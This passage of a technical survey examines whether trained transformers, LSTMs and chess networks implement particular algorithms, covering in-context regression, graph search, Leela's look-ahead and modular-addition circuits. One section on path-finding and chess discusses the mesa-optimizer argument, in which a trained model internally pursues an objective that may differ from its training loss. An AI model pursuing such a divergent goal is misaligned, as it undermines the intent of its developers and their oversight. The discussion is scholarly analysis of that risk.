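| Update | ŵ ← ŵ − c(Sŵ − Xᵀy) | M ← 2M − MSM, with ŵ = MXᵀy |
| Steps to reach error ε, up to constants | κ log(1/ε) | log κ + log log(1/ε) |
| Steps for κ = 100 and ε = one in a million | About 1,400 | About 11 |
| Highest power of S after k steps | About k | 2^(k+1) − 1 |

The third row uses natural logarithms for gradient descent and base 2 for Newton. Constants could change both figures. For example, if M starts as a multiple of S, Newton needs about 17 steps instead of 11. No plausible constant would bring 1,400 steps down to 12, so a 12-layer network that takes one step per layer cannot reach this accuracy with plain gradient descent.

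It is less clear whether a 12-layer transformer has enough layers for Newton's method. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, constructed a transformer that performs k iterations in k + 8 layers. Three of the extra layers set up the starting matrix and five turn the result into a prediction. With this construction, 12 layers allow only four iterations, and 11 iterations take 19 layers. An earlier construction needed 13 layers per iteration, according to *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024). These are upper bounds, and a trained network may need fewer layers.

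The newer construction also needs little width. For d = 20 the matrix M has 400 entries, but the position of example x holds only x and Mx, which is 40 numbers, so the matrix is spread across the prompt. Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer networks of different widths and found that those with 32 or 64 numbers per position matched least squares, while narrower ones did not.

### What the layers of a trained network predict

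Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on prompts with up to 40 noiseless examples and d = 20. They then froze it and trained a separate linear readout on the activations of each layer, so every layer gave its own prediction. This let them compare the network after l layers with an algorithm stopped after k steps.

Researchers compared the transformer with the algorithm in two ways. First, they measured the cosine similarity between the transformer's errors and the algorithm's errors on the same prompt. Second, they kept the examples fixed, asked the transformer for predictions on many new queries, and found the weight vector that best reproduced its answers. They compared this vector with the one the algorithm had computed. For each layer, they looked for the number of algorithm steps, k, that gave the highest similarity. If the transformer and the algorithm progress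 at the same rate, the best k should rise by a constant amount per layer.

Between layers 3 and 9, the number of Newton iterations that best matched the transformer rose by about three per layer, and the last few layers gave nearly the least-squares answer. The best-matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The similarity scores are much weaker evidence of which method the transformer uses than this pattern is. Its errors had a similarity of 0.991 with Newton's and 0.957 with gradient descent's, which is unsurprising because both methods end at the same answer.

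In a harder version of the task, the inputs varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half, and the directions changed with every prompt. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as before. A preconditioner stored in the network's weights would not explain this, because no fixed matrix would work for every prompt.

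The standard prompts also rule out plain gradient descent more firmly than their description suggests. κ depends on the examples drawn, although Fu and colleagues treat it as close to 1 whenever the inputs vary equally in all directions. For 40 random examples in 20 dimensions, κ is typically around 30, and gradient descent would need about 400 steps to reach an error of one in a million.

The number of steps that matched best also rose linearly for BFGS, a method that builds up an estimate of the curvature from successive gradients, so the trend isn't specific to Newton's method. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method.

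### Which methods the optimization bound covers

Fu and colleagues try to rule out more sophisticated gradient methods by citing a lower bound that Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin published in 1983. The bound applies to smooth and strongly convex functions, whose curvature lies between two positive limits. Methods that use only gradients need on the order of log(1/ε) steps on the hardest of these functions. Yossi Arjevani and colleagues proved a similar bound in 2016 for quadratic functions, which include the least-squares error. Newton's method needs on the order of log log(1/ε) steps, which is below both bounds.

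Bounds of this type need conditions on the dimension or on the form of the method. Like gradient descent, conjugate gradient uses S only by multiplying it with one vector at a time, yet in exact arithmetic it solves any problem with d weights in at most d steps, however small ε is. For d = 20 it would finish in 20 steps, which is too many for 12 layers at one step each, but not for the 24-layer network in which Fu and colleagues saw the same fast convergence. For that network, the case against conjugate gradient depends on their experiments, in which it converged more slowly than the transformer.

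The bound is also on the number of gradient evaluations, not layers. As in the shuffle example, one layer might do more than one step, but for the transformer to be using plain gradient descent, each layer would have to do hundreds of steps.

### Memory and the LSTM

Fu and colleagues trained a ten-layer LSTM on the same task. Its errors were much larger than the transformer's, and a readout from its first layer was as accurate as the full network's output, so the later layers were not refining an estimate. The LSTM's errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent (a similarity of 0.954, against 0.920 for Newton's method and 0.916 for ordinary gradient descent).

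Online gradient descent keeps one estimate of w and, at each new example, changes it just enough to fit that example. This can worsen the fit to earlier examples, and the LSTM was indeed more accurate on recent ones. In 20 dimensions, each random example removes on average a twentieth of the remaining squared error in w. After 40 examples, 13% of the error is left, while least squares is exact after 20.

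Fu and colleagues suggest that limited memory forces the LSTM to learn in this way. A theorem by Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019), in *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error*, seems to support them. It applies to learners that see random examples one at a time and cannot go back. If such a learner has at most d²/4 bits of memory, it needs on the order of d log log(1/ε) examples to find w to within a very small error ε with probability at least 2/3. With on the order of d² log(1/ε) bits, it can store d examples and solve for w. Like the streaming bounds described earlier, this one holds even if the learner can do unlimited computation between examples.

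For d = 20, however, d²/4 is only 100 bits, about three ordinary floating-point numbers. An LSTM with ten layers and 5.3 million weights has about 256 units per layer and a state of roughly 5,000 numbers. It could compute least squares from running totals of S and Xᵀy, which together have only 230 distinct entries, so the theorem does not explain the LSTM's errors. The theorem also assumes noise of up to 2^(−d/5), which is 1/16 for d = 20, but these prompts had none.

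Like the recurrent models that failed to copy strings, the LSTM had enough capacity but did not learn to use it well. The experiment doesn't show whether the obstacle was training or the operations an LSTM can perform at each step.

Memory might matter more when κ is large. Sharan and colleagues conjecture that for some badly conditioned data, even moderate accuracy requires either on the order of d² bits of memory or a number of examples that grows as a power of κ. They leave open what happens if the learner can reread its examples, as a transformer does in every layer. *Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory* (Marsden, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) considers algorithms that can request gradients at any point. It proves that with significantly fewer than d^1.25 bits of memory, such an algorithm needs many more gradients than the best methods with d² memory. But the functions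 in the proof are much less regular than a least-squares error, so that bound does not apply to regression either.

### A gradient method with Newton's speed

In 2024, Max Vladymyrov and colleagues reported a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges at second-order rates. Fu and colleagues cite it in a footnote as support, since they claim only that the network uses some second-order method. Someone who believes that transformers run gradient descent could also cite it as support.

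Such a variant changes the inputs as well as the labels. An attention layer can compute Sx for every example much as it computes a gradient, using inputs as values instead of labels. It can then replace each x, including the query, with x − γSx. The right answer to the query stays the same because every input is transformed in the same way, but the directions with the most curvature shrink most, so κ falls.

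Suppose the curvature takes only two values, one 100 times the other. If γ at each layer is half the inverse of the larger value, κ falls from 100 to about 25, 7, 2 and 1.1 over four layers. Six ordinary gradient steps with a well-chosen size then reduce the error below one in a million. This takes about ten layers in total, compared with 1,400 for plain gradient descent.

This doesn't contradict the optimization bounds, which apply to methods that query the gradients of a fixed problem, whereas here each layer changes the problem. The rate therefore rules out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but we can't use it to distinguish between Newton's method, this variant and other equally fast methods.

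Researchers can read the method from the weights if the network is simple enough. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with linear attention and no feedforward networks to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a task that includes predicting a label from examples. They expanded the algebra of its layers, found the same update rule in three settings, and proved that the rule converges at a second-order rate when all the data is available at once. This evidence is more specific than a matching convergence rate, but it depends on layers that reduce to short matrix formulas, and softmax layers with feedforward networks don't.

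### Behaviour outside the training distribution

Least squares works on any examples that determine w, whatever distribution they come from. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a study in which transformers trained on regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed. A network that fails in this way is not computing least squares in general. The transformers' behaviour was also related to the spectrum of the training data, which the researchers took as a sign of memorization.

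Poor results on larger inputs do not distinguish memorization from an iterative method tuned to a particular scale. In the example with s = 4, Newton's method converges only if the first guess is below 0.5. If a network starts from M = αS with α fixed in its weights, doubling all the inputs makes S four times as large and αS² sixteen times as large. A starting value that suited the training data would now make the error grow at every iteration. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can fail for the same reason. Inputs with a new pattern of directions but the same range of curvature would be a better test.

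Success on the training distribution doesn't determine which method a transformer uses either, because networks that agree on ordinary prompts can differ on others. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), a one-layer linear transformer applied its layer repeatedly before predicting w. Training with more repetitions brought it closer to a general gradient-descent solver and improved its results on new distributions, even though its loss on the original distribution was already zero. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that inputs designed to cause errors in one regression transformer often don't cause errors in another trained from a different random start, or in a classical algorithm.

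### Regression with one variable

A very small network makes it easier to look for one particular operation. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied regression with a single input variable, where least squares has a short formula:

prediction = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average input and output in the examples, C is the covariance of the inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and u is the new input. Attention can compute the averages and products, but the formula also requires a division.

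Hagiwara showed how layer normalization, a standard component, can perform the division. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. If the largest entries are V and −V, the standard deviation is proportional to V, so normalizing the vector divides the entry containing C by V. A network with two layers and four numbers per position can compute the whole formula this way.

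He then trained ten networks of this size on prompts with 50 noisy examples, using the least-squares prediction as the target and a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. In two of them, the reciprocal of the normalization's divisor had a correlation above 0.9 with 1/V. The most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably used another method.

A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026), changed the attention so that the query no longer entered the averages. Again two of the ten networks had a correlation above 0.9. This time one of those two was the most accurate of the ten, and a fit to its outputs recovered the terms of the formula almost perfectly. But four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size had nearly the same average error, 0.000061 compared with the network's 0.000058,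 so the outputs are too similar to establish that the network divides. The case for division depends on the correlation inside the network and on the network having only two layers, which is too few for four gradient steps if each layer performs one.

Hagiwara also made one intervention in the first study, on one of the two networks with a high correlation. He set every output weight except the largest to zero, and the predictions remained close to least squares. This shows which activation carries the answer, but not how the network computed it. Doubling the divisor in the second layer's normalization would be a more direct test. If the network uses that normalization to divide C by V, the slope of the predictions should halve.

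A similar test, altering the activations and observing what later layers do, could help with the larger networks. Fu and colleagues did not do this; they only compared the layers' predictions with those of known algorithms. Newton's method squares the error in its approximate inverse at each iteration, so an added error of 10% should fall to 1% and then to 0.01%. Plain gradient descent would reduce an added error by a fixed factor in each direction at each step. Researchers would first have to find where the network stores its estimate, which a readout of the final prediction does not reveal.

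## Path-finding and chess: whether a hard task requires internal search

Some tasks seem impossible to do well without search, which means considering several courses of action, working out where each one leads and picking the best. Before sacrificing a queen, for example, a chess player normally checks what happens if the opponent takes it. Concluding that a network that plays chess well must also search is another inference from a task to an algorithm, but it usually relies on informal arguments about simplicity instead of lower bounds.

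### The compression argument and a reply

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They were concerned with "mesa-optimizers", trained models that themselves search for outputs that score well on some objective. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger stressed that this objective may differ from the loss function used in training. The argument has three steps:

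1. Some tasks require a very complex policy, or rule for choosing actions.
2. Training tends to favour simple algorithms over complex ones.
3. A search procedure is a compact way to specify a complex policy.

Chess illustrates the third step. A program that tries every continuation to the end of the game needs little more than the rules and would play perfectly given enough time. A table of best moves would need an entry for each of roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions.

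The blog post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* accepts that search is compact but argues that training does not reward this kind of compactness. A short program can still take a long time to run. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and number of steps are already fixed, so a shorter program has no advantage, while search uses computation and memory that could support a better direct policy. As an example, the post considers a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. The best algorithm within those limits might be a loose collection of heuristics.

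The evidence on the second step is mixed. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which penalises strategies with long programs, predicted the behaviour of their transformers well. But the transformers Altabaa and colleagues trained could not learn parity, even though a short program can compute it. Even according to the post, training may produce search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

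Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". In the post, it means evaluating many candidates. In the comments, John Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes a problem and returns a solution, and points out that efficient methods evaluate few candidates. The narrower meaning is easier to test, because a network that searches in that sense should represent several alternatives and the consequences of each.

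### What the complexity of chess implies

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. Unlike the limit on tracking five shuffled objects, this result does not depend on an unproven conjecture, because EXPTIME is known to contain problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. A forward pass of a fixed-size transformer takes polynomial time, so no such transformer can play perfectly on boards of every size.

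This doesn't support internal search, because the bound applies to every procedure, including search. A network with too little time to search large boards exhaustively also has too little time to play perfectly on them by any other method.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because it is asymptotic and an 8-by-8 board has finitely many positions. It also concerns perfect play, which today's networks don't achieve.

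### Climbing a tree from the goal

Path-finding is a simpler test, because researchers can generate the problems and control which heuristics work. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, 2024) trained a six-layer decoder with 1.2 million weights on binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges of a tree, then a goal and the root, and the network must write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

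On the way down from the root, every fork is a choice, and choosing correctly seems to require exploring the branches. On the way up from the goal there is nothing to choose, because each node has only one parent. The network worked upwards:

1. The first layer copies the parent in each edge to the position of the child. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction.
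2. In each later layer, the final position looks up the parent of the last node it reached, and so climbs one level.

Six layers allow a climb of five edges. To test this account, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only passes on the identity of that node, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This is more specific evidence than an ordinary patching effect, because the researchers could use the hypothesis to predict which replacements would be harmless.

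For longer paths, the network used positions that were no longer needed, such as those of commas, to climb from other nodes at the same time. It then joined these partial paths to the one at the final position. Patching the spare positions after the fourth layer had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a large effect beyond that. The last two layers also contained a fallback heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This helps when the goal is more than one edge away, because a childless node can't lead to it.

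Pointer doubling would have covered the same distance in fewer layers, but the order of the input may have prevented it. The prompts in the analysis listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, so a node's grandparent appeared later in the list than the node did, and a position in a decoder can't attend to later positions.

The learned method compares no alternatives until it has to guess, even though the task looks as if it requires search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the same asymmetry for transformers that write out their steps. These transformers first find the path from goal to root, then reverse it to get the path from root to goal.

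### Merging sets of reachable points

In a general directed graph, a point can have several parents, so working backwards from the goal also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on acyclic graphs of this kind. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", roughly the number of steps one must explore to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

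What the networks learned depended on the training graphs. In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and a network trained on them did poorly at a lookahead of five. The researchers designed a "balanced" set in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

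They changed the network's individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, then altered parts of the input to see what each important weight depended on. In the algorithm they identified, the position for each point stores a set of points reachable from that point. At each layer, the position attends to a point on the boundary of this set and adds that point's set to its own. The set's reach can therefore double with every layer, as in pointer doubling. Unlike Brinkmann and colleagues' decoder, this network let every position attend to every other, so the order of the edges did not limit it.

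Merges of this kind accounted for almost all of the 2,000 examples the researchers examined, and the same analysis did not find the algorithm in an untrained network. However, the method discards attention operations that don't fit the proposed algorithm, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics. Many merges joined smaller sets than the largest available, so the reach did not always double. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 succeeded at lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not at longer ones.

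This is much closer to search, since the network explores every branch at once, including irrelevant ones. It also fits the concession in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, because the balanced graphs left few regularities to exploit. Where regularities exist, a network may not need to explore. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on graphs made of separate chains. The suggested reason is that a network can represent a grid in a few dimensions. If all the edges of a grid point right or up, for example, one point can be reached from another exactly when neither of its coordinates is smaller. Checking this takes two comparisons, however long the path is.

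As graphs grew, the share of eight-layer networks that learned the task fell towards zero, with 14 random starts per size. Lack of depth is an unlikely cause. A construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also doubles its reach with each layer, apart from three that do other work, so eight layers reach 32 steps, and Saparov and colleagues' graphs of 41 points need a lookahead of at most 20. Making the networks larger didn't help, and neither did letting them write out their search, although a written depth-first search needed only three layers. In Davidovich and Ringel's failures on shortest paths, too, the task fitted the budget but training did not find a solution.

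Depth can still affect which algorithm a network learns, but the effect depends on the training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that determines whether two points in a graph are connected. They proved that L layers can handle graphs in which the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L steps, or 27 for three layers. Training graphs within this limit favour the exact algorithm, while those beyond it favour a heuristic based on how many edges each point has. When they removed the graphs over the limit from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too. Knowing what the architecture could compute helped predict which method training would find, but only in combination with knowledge of the data.

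### Strong chess without explicit search

Chess has far more regularities than a random graph, so a network might play well by recognising them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play this way. They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a simple program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

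The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on the website Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also compared it with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which combine a neural network with explicit tree search.

| Player | Explicit search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
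| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, so we can't tell from a score at this level whether a player searches. A search of limited size is a function from positions to moves, and a network may be able to approximate that function by evaluating positions directly. Training a network on the results of a search doesn't determine whether it searches either, because the labels specify only the outputs.

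The network could still be searching internally by exploring continuations across its layers, since "without explicit search" describes the program around it. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, which rules out memorisation as the main explanation but doesn't distinguish learned evaluation from internal search, because both can generalise to new positions.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that deeper networks might be able to perform more search steps. With the number of weights held constant, a smaller version with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, compared with 40.5% for four layers, 79.5% for eight, 81.3% for 16 and 79.5% for 32. Depth evidently helps up to a point, but many kinds of evaluation also need several layers, and the deeper networks were narrower.

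Individual moves can be just as ambiguous. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a network finding a famous king march by the grandmaster Nigel Short as an example of long-term planning. The network might have calculated the march, or it might have learned that a king can safely advance when the opponent's pieces are tied down. Conversely, Ruoss and colleagues' network sometimes played completely won positions as if it had no plan. The labels are enough to explain this, since they gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or 30.

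### Future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of look-ahead inside Leela's move-choosing network, run without its external search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights and one position for each of the 64 squares.

By a rough count, the network has too little memory for exhaustive search. With about 30 legal moves per position, there are 30^5, or about 24 million, possible lines of five moves (counting each player's turn as one move). Each layer passes on 64 vectors of 768 numbers, or 49,152 numbers, so the network can't keep a separate value for every line, though it could still follow a few promising ones.

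The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker version doesn't, since these are more likely to require calculation. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's next move wins. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that affected Leela's output much more than the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original board, one square at a time.

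In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, the most sensitive other square gave an average reduction of only 0.55. One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

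A square can be important because it belongs to a familiar tactical pattern, even if the network hasn't simulated a future position. Another experiment by Jenner and colleagues tests more directly for simulation. Leela has attention heads that follow the movements of particular pieces. If the third move would bring a rook to h4, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except along the link to the rook's starting square. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use information about what a rook could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

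These experiments followed only one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and found weaker effects for the more distant ones. He also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other.

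This suggests that the network represents both lines, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must sum to one, so anything that weakens one line makes the other more likely. The network could compute the two lines independently, with the two competing only in the final softmax. That would count as search in a minimal sense, but a chess engine also uses what it finds in one line to decide which to examine next, and these experiments don't show the network doing that. Cruz says his results can't determine whether the network is truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. Which heads were important depended on whether the line ended in checkmate and which squares the moves shared, which would be unexpected if the network used a single general search routine.

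### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

A network can also look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move they would produce. In many puzzles that the network failed, the activations after an intermediate layer already yielded the correct move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

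The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the puzzles Leela failed and found much the same evidence of look-ahead. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Failing a puzzle is therefore not good evidence that look-ahead is absent. The training objective didn't cause the failures either. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move.

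Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When they shifted the activations in layer 13 to make the network less responsive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than preserve solutions the network had already found. Chess puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so part of the improvement may come from making the network more aggressive in general.

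## How far mechanistic evidence can identify an algorithm

The chess experiments found signs of look-ahead but left the network's procedure uncertain. For some much smaller tasks, researchers have described nearly every step a network takes. The most studied of these is modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and P − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P. Complexity bounds rule out almost no algorithms for this task because its size is fixed. For P = 113, there are only 12,769 possible inputs, and a machine that reads the numbers one at a time needs just 6.8 bits to store the first.

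### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using a random 30% of the possible pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it could not have been looking up memorised answers for them. The researchers found that it represents numbers as angles.

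The network places a at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times that 0 to P − 1 wrap around the circle. The network then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

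If P is 7 and k is 1, each number is 51.4° further around the circle than the last. To add 3 and 5, the network starts from angles of 154.3° and 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identities give the summed angle a cosine of 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and a sine of −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle for 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

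With one frequency, the neighbouring answers also score quite highly. Adding the scores from a second frequency separates them:

| Candidate answer | 1 | 0 or 2 | 3 or 6 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

This matters more for larger P. With P = 113 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

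The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Ten directions in the feedforward layer's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, carried the information needed for the output. Along each direction, the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss halved when they kept only these ten directions, and that the network did worse than uniform guessing when they removed them. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3%. This is a more specific test than ordinary activation patching because it substitutes the proposed computation for the network's own.

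The network improved on new pairs long after it had fitted the training pairs, a pattern known as grokking. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss on both sets of pairs stayed flat while the circular method formed alongside the memorised answers. The researchers could see this because removing the five frequencies from the output increasingly hurt the network's performance on the training pairs.

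A recurrent network can learn a similar method. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on the same task and found six frequencies. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might have concluded that none mattered. Removing three together reduced accuracy to 87.3%, removing four to 28.3%, and removing all six to chance.

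### Clocks and pizzas

Finding that a network arranges numbers on a circle does not establish how it adds them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every position always received the same weight. Both kinds learned to arrange the numbers on a circle, but they used the circle differently to add.

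The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. This method multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which ordinary attention can do because its weights depend on the input. The other network had constant attention, so it could not use this method. Instead, it averaged the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The method is called the Pizza because these lines divide the circle into slices.

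Pairs whose sum is 8 show the difference between the two methods. On the circle for P = 7, the midpoint's distance from the centre is 1 for 4 and 4, 0.62 for 3 and 5, and 0.22 for 2 and 6. The midpoint's direction from the centre is 205.7° for the first two pairs and the opposite, 25.7°, for the third. Doubling either angle gives 51.4°, the angle for 1. A feedforward layer can approximate this doubling using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

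The distance from the centre remains in the score:

| | Score for answer c | Score for the right answer to 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) | 1, 0.62, 0.22 |

In a Pizza network, the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs a and b. Zhong and colleagues measure this with "distance irrelevance", which is how much that score varies among input pairs with the same difference, divided by how much it varies over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference explains nearly all the variation. The network with constant attention had a value of 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention had 0.85.

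"The Clock and the Pizza" compares how sensitive each score is to the two inputs. The Clock's multiplication makes these sensitivities differ, whereas the Pizza's averaging treats the inputs alike. The sensitivities were 99% similar in the network with constant attention and 33% similar in the other. With one circle isolated at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock figure is high because the formulas share a factor, so a good fit alone would have been weak evidence.

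The researchers mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found that networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Knowing which operations were available thus helped predict the algorithm on a task where depth and memory bounds could not, although networks near the transition may combine the two algorithms.

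These two methods don't account for all the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' criterion for a circular arrangement, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later work. "Pizza" is also a family of computations, which the researchers define by its output pattern rather than by a particular circuit because they proved that a broad class of symmetric formulas produces the same dependence on a − b. As with the signatures for tracking shuffles, the pattern doesn't identify every step of the computation, though it can rule out a Clock.

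*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a description that would cover the different solutions. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Both add up waves that line up only at the right answer, but they produce those waves by different operations.

### Structure that depends on the coordinates

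Networks trained on modular multiplication once seemed to use a much less orderly method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that they used all the frequencies about equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to measuring the wrong frequencies.

Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if we write the numbers as powers of a single base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, 4 and 5, to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The answer is 3³, or 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. If we place the numbers around the circle in the order of their exponents, a Clock can multiply them. When the researchers measured frequencies with the numbers in this order, only a few were large, and the neurons formed clear groups.

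A failure to find a simple pattern is therefore weak evidence that no simple algorithm exists. In this case researchers knew enough group theory to choose better coordinates, but nobody knows which coordinates to choose for most of what language models do.

### Two accounts of combining shuffles

The same question arises when a network receives two shuffles of five objects and must name their product. The depth bound for long sequences doesn't apply to this task because the input is only two shuffles. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which researchers train on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and test on the other 8,640. Two groups of researchers examined networks trained on this task and described different algorithms.

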